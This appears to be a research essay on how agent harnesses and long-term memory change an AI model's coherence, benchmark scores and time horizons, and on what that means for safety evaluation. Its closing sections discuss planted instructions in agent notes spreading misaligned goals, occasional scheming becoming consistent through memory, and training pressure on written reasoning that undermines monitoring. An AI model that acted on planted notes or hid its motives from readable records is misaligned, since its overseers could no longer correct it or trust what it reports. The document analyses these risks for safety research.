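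The largest recent gains are on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the agent has to discover by playing. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in this harness and 99.9% in one that also preserved the model's reasoning between calls and used compaction in long conversations. The second run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the first.

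More reasoning did not make up for what the standard harness discarded. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than at maximum effort in the standard one. The scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had tripled when OpenAI made the same two changes in July. Opus 5 scored 99.95% in a harness from Strands Agents, compared with its existing score of 30.16%.

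Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and Sol only 7.8%, so Astra needed the better harness less. It still gained 37 points with the better harness. The standard harness discarded reasoning that the model could have reused, so the comparison mainly shows how much a poor harness can hold back even a very strong model.

### Which parts of a harness last

The parts of a harness most likely to disappear are those that correct a model's bad habits. Anthropic's resets made up for Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early, and they became what Anthropic calls "dead weight" when Opus 4.5 stopped doing this. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) predicts that detailed instructions and retrieval tricks will also become unnecessary. It describes separate roles and context management as less likely to lose their value as models improve, and notes that any task longer than the context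 window will need some harness.

Training may not be able to replace everything else a harness does, either. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) studied harnesses that call a model repeatedly to search for a solution, for example by backtracking from dead ends. The researchers tried to train a model of the same size to reproduce the behaviour of the model and harness together. They showed that a model can be capable of every step and still be unable to represent the whole computation. A larger model or more reasoning steps might overcome this, so the result doesn't show that any particular harness will always be necessary.

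On a fixed task, a more elaborate harness probably helps a model less once the model is strong enough to do most of the task alone. The bug-fixing results support this, although high scores exaggerate the decline and very weak models also gain little. On harder tasks, the help can persist or even grow, as it did for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ProgramBench. The evidence for this is more limited, since it comes mainly from two families of open models and Rajasekaran's case studies.

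Long-running agents will probably stay in the second situation for some time, because developers give stronger models longer and harder jobs. Their harnesses will also need regular revision. Anthropic warns that parts built for an older model can hold back a newer one. Removing those parts would then improve performance without any change to the model's weights.

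## Whether a harness change could produce an abrupt jump

An "abrupt" jump in coherence could mean any of three things:

- One change of harness greatly lengthens the tasks that an existing model can finish.
- A gain, large or small, reaches most users of the model within days.
- A modest gain carries an agent past a point where the consequences change sharply, for example because it can now finish a plan that it almost always failed before.

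How fast a harness change spreads and how much it improves performance are separate questions. Thousands of developers could install a new harness in a week and gain only two points on a benchmark. A company could also double its agents' time horizon with a memory system that takes its competitors a year to copy. The most defensible part of the overhang argument is that harnesses are easy to write and copy, but that supports only a fast spread.

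### How much a harness could gain by preventing errors

Suppose, as in the formula for compounding errors, that at every step an agent has the same probability *p* of making an error from which it never recovers, whatever happened at earlier steps. Its 50% horizon is then about 0.69/*p* steps. (The 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2.)

Let *s* be the share of these fatal errors that a harness could in principle prevent, such as those caused by a forgotten instruction or a lost plan. Let *c* be the fraction of these preventable errors that a new harness does prevent. The error probability then falls from *p* to *p*(1 − *sc*), and the 50% horizon grows by a factor of 1/(1 − *sc*).

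With *c* at 0.9, the horizon grows by a factor of about 1.4 if *s* is 0.3 and about 5.3 if *s* is 0.9. Even a perfect harness can't multiply the horizon by more than 1/(1 − *s*). A tenfold jump therefore requires at least nine-tenths of fatal errors to come from problems such as forgetting and losing track, rather than from lack of skill.

Under the formula, a small fix can also have a large effect. If developers remove errors in equal portions, each a tenth of the original total, the first portion lengthens the horizon by 11% and the fifth by 20%, but the ninth doubles it, from five times the original length to ten. A jump like that is possible only if changes to the harness can remove almost all errors.

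Real errors are not independent, and this can make the formula too generous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Its preferred statistical model allows repeated runs of one system on the same task to succeed or fail together. A harness that removed only random slips would not help with tasks that a model fails every time, and GPT-5 failed some of METR's tasks every time.

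The formula's estimate can also be too low, because errors may become more likely as the context window fills. In an extreme case, the chance of error at each step is proportional to the number of steps since the harness last cleared the window, and clearing it loses nothing. If an agent has an even chance of completing 100 steps when the window is never cleared, clearing it every ten steps gives the agent an even chance of completing about 1,000.

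Agents in good harnesses seem to be far from this case, since regular fresh sessions barely changed GPT-5.5's average score in *EdgeBench*'s 12-hour runs.

A large jump is still possible in theory. If a model can perform each step of a computation but can't represent the full computation, as in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, adding a harness could make a whole class of problems solvable at once. Larger models eventually did better without the harness than the original model did with it, so scale can also produce the same ability.

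### What a gain is worth in months

One way to judge the size of a jump is by how long ordinary progress would take to produce the same gain. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), puts the doubling time of AI time horizons at about 3.6 months. At that rate, multiplying the horizon by *g* takes about 3.6 × log₂ *g* months, so a tenfold gain equals about 12 months of progress.

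The table applies this to the error model.

| Share of fatal errors a harness could prevent | Gain if it prevents 90% of them | Months of progress | Gain if it prevents all of them | Months of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37-fold | 1.6 | 1.43-fold | 1.9 |
| 0.6 | 2.17-fold | 4.0 | 2.50-fold | 4.8 |
| 0.9 | 5.26-fold | 8.6 | 10-fold | 12.0 |

Even the most favourable row brings forward by a year something that the trend would deliver anyway, if it continues.

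When progress is faster, the same gain from a harness equals fewer months of progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, then every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 in 2025. A harness that doubled the horizon therefore once equaled about seven months of progress, but only about four and a half at the 2025 pace. The commenter who guessed in 2025 that very heavy spending at run time could bring results 6 to 12 months sooner was describing a gain of roughly 2.6-fold to 6.5-fold at that year's pace.

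The doubling time is fairly well established. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error matters less when comparing two harnesses on the same tasks, because it shifts both results in the same direction.

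It is less clear that 3.6 months is the right figure for work that is hard to check. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR found leading models could finish checkable tasks that take a person about a working week. But when METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, its staff judged none of the results good enough to use. Faisal also notes that most of the human completion times in the new task set are estimates.

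In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style extrapolations with OpenAI's and Google's published data on their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted.

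These comparisons mix different tasks and ways of measuring, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. But if horizons grow more slowly on messy work, a harness that doubled them there would be equivalent to more than 3.6 months of progress. Long-term plans to gain money or influence probably resemble messy work more than they resemble METR's software tasks.

### Jumps in the record

METR has not measured a large jump in time horizon from a harness alone. It compared Claude Code and Codex with its own harnesses and found no clear advantage for either product. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI trained to work across context windows, was in line with the time-horizon trend.

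The best-documented break in the trend coincided with a change in training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures: Epoch's index of general capability, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score and a score based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, the researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and tested how well each predicted later results.

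Three of the four measures had accelerated. Two straight lines fit them best, one for models that reason at length before answering and one for models that do not. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. WeirdML showed no acceleration, possibly because it allows only five submissions and no outside tools, conditions that recent training has not focused on. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a break in the trend.

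Epoch AI cannot say which part of the change was responsible, because companies did more reinforcement learning, had models write out their reasoning and used more computing power on each answer, all within a few months. Better harnesses could have contributed to the rise in METR's measure. They probably don't explain the mathematics score, because a competition problem doesn't require the model to remember anything from an earlier session.

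Even this training change did not produce an abrupt jump in time horizons. Greenblatt had thought an eight-hour horizon by August 2025 was plausible if companies scaled up reinforcement learning successfully. GPT-5, released that month, reached 2 hours 17 minutes. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been somewhat faster than before, without any very large jumps.

One of the fastest rises since then, which Ajeya Cotra of METR describes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), also came with a new model. Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra does not take the 12 hours literally. With intervals that wide, METR could easily miss a doubling caused by a change of harness.

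Harness changes have had larger effects on other benchmarks. The error model allows a rough comparison between these effects and the trend. If all tasks in a benchmark have the same number of steps, and a new harness raises the success rate from *a* to *b*, the horizon grows by a factor of ln *a* / ln *b*.

| Change of harness | Success rate | Implied gain in horizon | Months of METR's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
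| Opus 4.5 on CORE-Bench, from CORE-Agent to Claude Code | 42% → 78% | 3.5-fold | 6.5 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus on WeaveBench, from Claude Code to Ma and colleagues' harness | 51.8% → 80.7% | 3.1-fold | 5.8 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with Ma and colleagues' harness | 69.7% → 77.2% | 1.4-fold | 1.7 |

These are generous estimates of the harness's effect, since CORE-Agent probably suited Opus 4.5 badly and Qwen used far more tokens on WeaveBench with the new harness. The gain also depends heavily on the task. With the same harness, Qwen improved threefold on one benchmark and much less on another.

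The formula is useless close to 100%. If ARC-AGI-3 scores were simple success rates, GPT-6 Astra's rise from 62.7% to 99.9% would imply a gain of several hundredfold, because hardly any failures remain. The improvement on that benchmark was abrupt, but we can't tell from the games how much longer a task Astra could have managed.

### More reliable success and wider reach

A harness can raise an agent's score by helping the agent succeed more often at tasks it could already solve sometimes, or by letting it solve tasks it never solved before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) separated these effects by running each agent many times on every task. They compared its average single-attempt success rate with its coverage, the share of tasks it solved at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

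In one experiment, a coding agent rewrote the harness while the model being tested stayed fixed. On LawBench, where the model must identify the criminal charges in a legal case, the new harness raised the success rate of the small model GPT-OSS-20B by 25 points. That put it 16 points ahead of the larger GPT-OSS-120B in the original harness. With 64 attempts per case, however, the larger model solved 60% of the cases and the smaller one 56%.

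Most of the small model's gain came from solving the same cases more reliably. In its original harness, it solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. With the new harness, it solved 49 of those and seven others. Those 49 cases accounted for 21 of the 25 points gained.

Harnesses helped more with coverage when the agent could gather information. For one question about the film *Blow Out*, the original harness used the question itself as its second search query and never found the article it needed in 128 attempts. With one small change to a search rule, the new harness instead searched for the name it had just discovered. It found the article 125 times and answered correctly 122 times.

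The effect did not extend to hard questions as a group. On the hard part of HotpotQA, the question set that this example comes from, Qwen3-8B solved 71% of questions at least once in the original harness and 71% to 73% in the two improved ones. Qwen3-32B solved 78%. Kim and colleagues examined all 40 harnesses from one search, and none let the smaller model match the larger one on these questions. A further search that emphasised hard questions made the model succeed more often, but did not increase the number of questions it solved at least once. Results were better on the hard part of AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated phone and web applications, where the share of tasks solved at least once rose from 83% to between 89% and 92%. But the same model also reached 92% when it was set to reason for longer.

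These findings are evidence against a harness suddenly giving a model new skills. They are weaker evidence against a jump in coherence, because long tasks depend on doing familiar steps reliably. If a job has ten steps and a harness raises the success rate of each from 80% to 95%, the chance of finishing rises from 11% to 60% without any new skill. But the job will still fail if it includes a step that the model never gets right, however reliable the other steps become. Most of the chemistry problems in the study were like such a step, with 68 of 100 still unsolved after 64 attempts with the new harness.

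### How fast a gain would spread

The search for better harnesses is already partly automated. Each search by Kim and colleagues ran for 20 rounds, and in each round Opus 5 studied earlier harnesses and their failures before proposing up to two new ones. The result is ordinary code that others can copy and run within minutes.

Reusing a harness's code on new tasks does not guarantee the same gain. Kim and colleagues applied the harness they had developed for classifying text to three new sets of texts. With 64 attempts per item, the share of items it solved was 6 to 11 points lower than with the original harness. This was because its code used a prompt that allowed several answers whenever a task had many possible labels with short names. That prompt suited LawBench, where a case can involve several charges, but not a set of bank customers' questions that each had one correct label.

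Some of a reported gain may also be specific to the benchmark. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) divides gains from automatic harness improvement into overfitting to the benchmark, extra computation at run time and a remainder, which it treats as an upper limit on general improvement.

A better harness may not improve results until a model has trained in it. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (Mu, 2026) distinguishes a harness's ceiling, the best result any model could achieve in it, from the mismatch between the harness and a particular model. A new harness may have a higher ceiling and still score worse at first because the model has learned habits that suit the old one. In tests on small web-browsing tasks, every such harness overtook the original after the model trained in it.

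Mu's result means that a harness change could produce a large gain without that gain spreading quickly. Everyone could get the software immediately, but only those who could train the model would get the full gain, and only after training it. The result also means that people can wrongly dismiss a harness that would later prove important if they only try it briefly with an existing model.

Inside an AI company, even a modest gain might speed up the next one. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. It acknowledges significant uncertainty in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence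 that METR found most informative. The estimate does not separate better harnesses from better models, but it does suggest that agents that work coherently for longer could bring the next improvement in either one sooner.

### Smooth gains and sharp thresholds

An agent can cross a threshold without a sudden change in its underlying ability. For a plan that needs 700 steps in a row without a fatal error, the table shows the chance of success as the error rate halves.

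| Error rate per step | 50% horizon in steps | Chance of completing 700 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 138 | 3% |
| 0.25% | 277 | 17% |
| 0.125% | 554 | 42% |
| 0.0625% | 1,109 | 65% |

Each row doubles the horizon, which takes 3.6 months at METR's trend. The chance of success rises from 3% to 42% in about seven months of ordinary progress. A harness that cut the error rate to a quarter would produce the same rise at once. The threshold therefore increases the effect of a given improvement, but it isn't evidence that a harness can produce that improvement.

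The sharpness of the threshold depends on what happens when an attempt fails. If an agent can try the 700-step plan repeatedly with no penalty, a 3% chance of success per attempt gives it an even chance of succeeding at least once in 23 attempts. The plan therefore becomes feasible well before the agent is reliable. The threshold is sharper when a failed attempt alerts people, who can then stop the next one. Plans of different lengths would also become feasible at different times, so there is no reason to expect one threshold for all dangerous behaviour.

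Some apparent jumps come from how people measure ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, the way the Celsius scale does. A small change in a benchmark score can therefore correspond to a large change in ability, or the reverse.

Nguyen and Fithian found that, in METR's data, tasks that take people half an hour were not much harder for AI systems than tasks that take two minutes. Raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. A harness that moved GPT-4 from its estimated four-minute horizon to 15 minutes would have looked impressive on the chart but changed little. The best current models have horizons well above this range, at task lengths where difficulty rises more steadily.

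### What standard benchmarks could miss

Benchmarks might miss a jump caused by a harness change because they test models in only a few harnesses. METR partly avoids this problem by choosing a harness for each new model. When METR (2026) moved to a new testing framework and a larger set of tasks, it re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and the new estimates generally fell within the old margins of error.

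Those 14 were fewer than half of the 33 models METR had measured before. METR left out others because they were no longer available, were far behind the leading models when released, or needed substantial changes to work with the new software. These omissions make an overhang hard to observe. If someone invents a much better harness a year after a model's release, evaluators will mostly use it with newer models, and any gain will appear on the chart as progress between models. Harnesses could therefore contribute part of every step in a steady trend.

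A sudden, large gain from a harness would be harder to overlook. Anyone who found such a harness could run it on several current models and publish the scores, as happened with CORE-Bench and ARC-AGI-3. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to look for such gains in programming. An improvement that appears only after weeks of use is more likely to be missed.

METR keeps its runs independent, with a limit on tokens and time, so nothing an agent learns in one run can help in the next. METR also says its tasks are closer to what a new hire or freelance contractor could do than to the work of someone who knows the project. Most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code. An agent that gathered this knowledge over several months could improve greatly at its job while its METR score stayed the same.

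### Memory that builds up over months

Accumulated memory is therefore the strongest remaining candidate for a large gain from software alone. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that agents could keep learning after deployment without changes to the main model's weights. One process would update stored knowledge as the agent works, and a slower one would improve the rules for managing it. The paper acknowledges that current agents cannot reliably improve from experience over long deployments. Many benchmarks also test only whether an agent can recall a fixed history, not whether its experience improves its later actions.

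*Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes Recuris, a memory system that records which stored skill an agent used, in what situation and with what result, then revises the skills for future tasks. The revised skills lead to new experiences, which lead to further revisions. The language model and the revision procedure stay fixed.

The measured gains from such memory are gradual. In *PraMem* (2026), a model practised predicting people's behaviour over long periods and wrote down what it learned. Its accuracy was 79.0% after ten rounds of practice, 83.5% after 40 and 84.7% after 80. The memory grew at first, then levelled off as later rounds mostly corrected what was already there. *EdgeBench* also found that the advantage of accumulated experience built up over a 12-hour run, and that average progress followed smooth curves.

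Using memory well may again require training. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) added a second model that kept notes for an agent and decided when to remind it of something. Without training, the second model slightly lowered the agent's score on the practice tasks. After training, it raised the agent's success rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 37.6% to 41.1%, with the agent's own weights unchanged. By the rough formula above, that is a 1.1-fold gain in horizon, or about two weeks of progress on METR's trend.

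*Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) concludes that improving a single part of an agent rarely produces long-horizon ability, which is a reason to doubt that one breakthrough in memory would be enough. An agent that works for a very long time has to compress and forget, so its memory format, update timing and model design all have to change together.

None of these experiments lasted for months, so they can't rule out a larger effect over that long. A memory system that worked would probably first change the rate of improvement, with the same model getting better at its job each week. An abrupt jump could come later, once an agent had built up a year of useful experience and its owner could copy its files to thousands of others in an afternoon. Each would start work with that experience, at least on jobs similar to the first agent's.

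## What changes for safety if coherence comes from outside the weights

A judgement that a model is safe can go out of date while its weights stay the same. AI companies do much of their safety testing before a release. Anthropic, for example, describes the tests in its system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as pre-deployment evaluations. People then run the model for months, sometimes in harnesses that did not exist when the company tested it. An owner who copies a year of one agent's notes to thousands of others also changes what those agents can do without a new release.

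### How a safety judgement expires

Suppose a developer considers a model safe partly because it almost never finishes a certain dangerous plan. If every step carries the same chance of an error that ends the plan, a harness that multiplies the model's 50% horizon by *g* raises the chance of finishing from *S* to *S*^(1/*g*), so doubling the horizon raises a 1% chance to 10%.

To be confident that the chance of success will stay below 10% if the horizon doubles, the developer has to show that it is below 1% in the test harness, which takes about 300 runs with no successes. The earlier, generous estimate for Claude Code on CORE-Bench was a 3.5-fold gain in horizon. To allow for a gain that large, the developer would have to show that the chance is below 0.03%, which takes about 9,500 runs. Testing shorter parts of the plan is more practical, but the developer then has to assume that errors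 on the parts predict errors on the whole.

When a better harness appears, a company that runs a model on its own servers can add monitoring, restrict some uses or withdraw the model. A company that has published the weights can't withdraw them, because people keep the copies they have downloaded. Those people can also train their copies to suit the new harness, which Mu found is sometimes necessary to get the full gain. The original safety judgement about an open-weight model therefore has to hold for as long as anyone uses it.

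### METR's elicitation guidelines

In 2024, METR (formerly ARC Evals) published an early set of example guidelines to help evaluators estimate what a model could do with a moderate amount of further elicitation, without having to do all of that work themselves.

Evaluators start with basic fine-tuning and the best available harness, which must at least let the model reason in writing, use a command line and manage tasks that outgrow its context window. They then run practice tasks, read the failures and treat them according to how easily someone could fix them:

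- Some failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug might cut off the instructions, or the agent might submit an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Evaluators fix these even in the final test, or count the run as a success.
- Others have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical concept. Evaluators try to reduce these on the practice tasks but let them stand in the final test.
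- A fix may also help on some tasks and do harm on others. Longer summaries, for instance, preserve more information but fill the window sooner. Evaluators may correct such failures in the final test or work on them only in practice.

At the end, the evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin covers likely improvements. METR suggests checking both claims later. Another team could try to beat the result, and the evaluators could compare their projection with what the model eventually achieves.

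METR's 2024 guidelines are weakest on coherence. They list forgetting the goal and struggling to compress a long task into the context window among the failures with no obvious fix. Harness designers have since worked on these problems. An evaluator who followed the guidelines would leave such failures in the results, and only the safety margin would account for the possibility that a later harness could prevent them. METR called its recommendations informed guesses and had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

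Evaluators also have limited time. According to Starace, METR's time-horizon paper describes two to three engineer-weeks of harness tuning for two of its models and less for the rest, and treats the results as reasonable lower bounds. Users of a popular model can put in far more effort than that within days of its release.

### Reassessment after release

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic now periodically reassesses its models and publishes Risk Reports on their safety "at the time of publication". According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, these reports appear every three to six months and cover all publicly deployed models, as well as models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks. In May 2026, Anthropic refined its rules for updating the assessment of a single model between reports (Anthropic, 2026).

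In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", because incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. The models' behaviour, rather than a better harness, prompted the change.

Regular reports will show the effect of a better harness only if the company repeats its tests with that harness. Good elicitation takes time, and companies sometimes skip parts of it. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had run some evaluations without basic techniques such as prompting the model to reason in writing. It also lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six to avoid rushed elicitation. The longer interval could improve each test, but it could also leave a new harness untested for longer.

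One threshold in Anthropic's policy comes close to describing a dangerous level of coherence. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". Anthropic recommends that the developer of such a system make a strong argument that the system will not commit sabotage that substantially raises the risk of a global catastrophe. At first, the argument may rely heavily on what the system cannot do. Such an argument is especially vulnerable to a new harness, which can remove a limitation without changing the model.

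### Whether a harness changes measured safety

A harness could also affect how safely a model behaves. According to *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026), leading companies use harnesses when they test for dangerous capabilities, but not for the standard benchmarks of bias, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and truthfulness in their model cards. Gringras tested six models on four such benchmarks, first by asking each question directly and then through three harnesses. The study analysed 60,112 of the 62,808 responses collected and excluded the rest.

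| Harness | How it answers a question | Change in safe answers, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | Reasons in a loop with three simple tools | −0.8 |
| Multi-agent | A second call criticises the answer and the first may revise it | −0.8 |
| Map-reduce | Splits the question, answers the parts separately and combines the answers | −7.3 |

Map-reduce usually removed the multiple-choice options when it split a question, and a question's format can itself affect scores considerably. When Gringras put the same questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form, the scores differed by about 5 to 20 points, partly because the study graded the two forms differently.

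A harness that combined several answers barely changed the number of safe or correct answers when the format was held constant and every call received the full question. On multiple-choice questions, models gave 772 such answers out of 1,100 both with and without the harness. On open-ended questions, they gave 837 with it and 843 without it. The original map-reduce harness had left out answer options, and restoring them recovered 40% to 91% of the loss in safety for four models but none for a fifth, Llama 4. Much of the apparent loss therefore came from a change in the question.

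The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, so a company that relied on the average could badly misjudge its own model.

The study provides little evidence about long-running agents. Its items were single questions, so they could not show whether an agent keeps to a safety rule for hours. None of the three harnesses had long-term memory or could retrieve outside information, and production frameworks appeared only in small exploratory comparisons. The study did not test for deception or for the ability to carry out cyberattacks or help make biological weapons.

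### How notes can change an agent's goals

Memory was the most important omission because it can change what an agent tries to do as well as what it can do. An agent rereads its notes in every session, so a mistaken or planted instruction in them gets many chances to take effect. If the instruction has a 2% chance of influencing any one session, the chance that it influences at least one of 100 sessions is 87%.

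Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan, whom Willison quotes, point out that summarising an agent's history may not remove a planted instruction, because the summary may include it. Clearing the history removes the instruction along with everything else recorded there. Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* that agents in later sessions can adopt a harmful goal left in persistent notes, even after 100 sessions of unrelated work.

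An agent's goals could also shift without an attacker. *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* (Herd, 2025) argues that developers will give agents memory because an agent that learns on the job is worth much more, and that some of the beliefs an agent stores will change how it applies its values. In Herd's example, an agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that AI agents are a type of person. Once it stores that conclusion, it applies the same values to AI agents too.

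Herd doubts that developers can neatly separate this kind of learning from the kind that makes agents useful. He thinks an agent that reflects on its beliefs may become more consistent, which could help or harm alignment. When he wrote, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning, and his evidence was mostly anecdotal, such as cases of chatbots with memory claiming to be self-aware. He proposed letting agents with existing memory systems form beliefs in simple text-based worlds and observing how their values changed.

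Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* connects Herd's argument to coherence by suggesting that an AI that schemes only occasionally at the start of its deployment might come to scheme consistently through updates to its long-term memory. The consistency would then come from the memory rather than from the model itself.

Experiments have found milder versions of these effects. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) gave agents stored memories of preferences, such as impatience or concern about cost, and then set them tasks where those preferences did not apply. The preferences still affected the agents' tool settings in all eight models. The settings got worse at a rate of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the memories were neutral. The researchers had refined the 105 scenarios to provoke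 the problem, so these rates do not show how often it happens in ordinary use.

An agent can also relearn its own mistakes from memory. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a cycle in which an agent infers a faulty rule from its experience, acts on it, then studies the record of those actions and infers the same rule again. They tested three models on three sets of simulated tasks, with ten rounds of memory updates and no change to the weights. The table gives the success rate on new tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and task set.

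| What the agent keeps | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ReAct) | 40.6% |
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Rules inferred from those attempts | 49.0% |
| Both records and rules | 49.3% |
| Records, with temporary guidance that the harness discards after each task | 59.9% |

Every kind of memory helped on average, but adding stored rules to the records lowered the score by about 4 points. The loss was largest for Llama-4-Scout, the weakest model, while Gemma-4-31B did slightly better with both records and rules. The last design also learns which kind of guidance to use, so its lead does not come only from discarding the guidance.

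Wang and colleagues found that later rules were associated with earlier ones, which is consistent with the cycle but does not prove that the cycle caused the lower scores. The faulty rules also concerned how to do a task, so the experiment does not show that an agent's goals change in the same way.

Memory can keep goals stable too. *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, points out that agents tend to choose locally sensible actions and lose sight of the overall objective. Keeping a written goal in the agent's context reduces this drift, and a standing note might have preserved Summer Yue's instruction to wait before deleting her mail. But notes preserve bad instructions as well as good ones, so safety depends heavily on who can write to them and who checks them.

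### Whether readable notes make agents safer

People can at least read the notes. Christiano's 2023 case for agents built from readable parts rests on this. He compared two ways of reaching the same level of ability: a larger model trained as a whole, or a weaker model that works through steps people can understand. He thought the second was safer for three reasons:

- The agent can choose each step by predicting what a person would approve of. Developers then have less need to reward it for a measurable final result, which it might learn to achieve by cheating.
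- Weaker models suffice. Christiano thought that a model was more likely to deceive its developers the more complex it was, so relying on simpler ones would reduce the risk.
- People can see what the system is doing and why, and can change individual parts.

In *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue that language agents behave more predictably because they pursue goals that people specify in ordinary language and store in readable form.

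Some of the evidence supports Christiano. Without retraining, Qwen in Ma and colleagues' harness outscored the stronger Opus in plain Claude Code, so a harness can sometimes replace a more capable model. Anthropic's engineer and Wang and colleagues also improved their systems without retraining. The engineer made an overly lenient checker stricter by reading its logs and rewriting its prompt, and Wang and colleagues improved their agents by changing what the memory kept.

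But Christiano compares agents of equal ability, where a better harness makes up for a weaker model. A developer who puts that harness around the strongest available model gets a more capable agent instead. Readable notes still help people supervise that agent, but the benefit of using a simpler model is lost.

A further objection is that training inside harnesses may make plans and notes less faithful to what drives the system. If the reward depends on how the model's reasoning looks, the model can learn to write reasoning that scores well. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic accidentally exposed about 8% of the model's written reasoning to the reward function while training Mythos. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and it went unnoticed for a long time. Training pressure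 therefore reached text that people hoped to use for supervision, though this does not show that the text became misleading.

Developers may apply such pressure to notes on purpose. During training, Cursor rewards Composer's summaries when they lead to a finished task. That should favour accurate summaries, since a false one will often cause the next stretch of work to fail. The reward does not encourage the model to record why it chose a course of action, or to write in a way that people find easy to follow. A summary could therefore describe the state of the code reliably without explaining the agent's motives.

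Deleting a faulty rule from an agent's notes may not be enough to correct them. Wang and colleagues point out that the records of what the agent did while following the rule remain, and the agent can infer the rule again from those. Someone repairing the agent also has to find these records and any later rules that came from them. Changing the notes does not remove a harmful goal that the model learned in training, which would persist in any harness.
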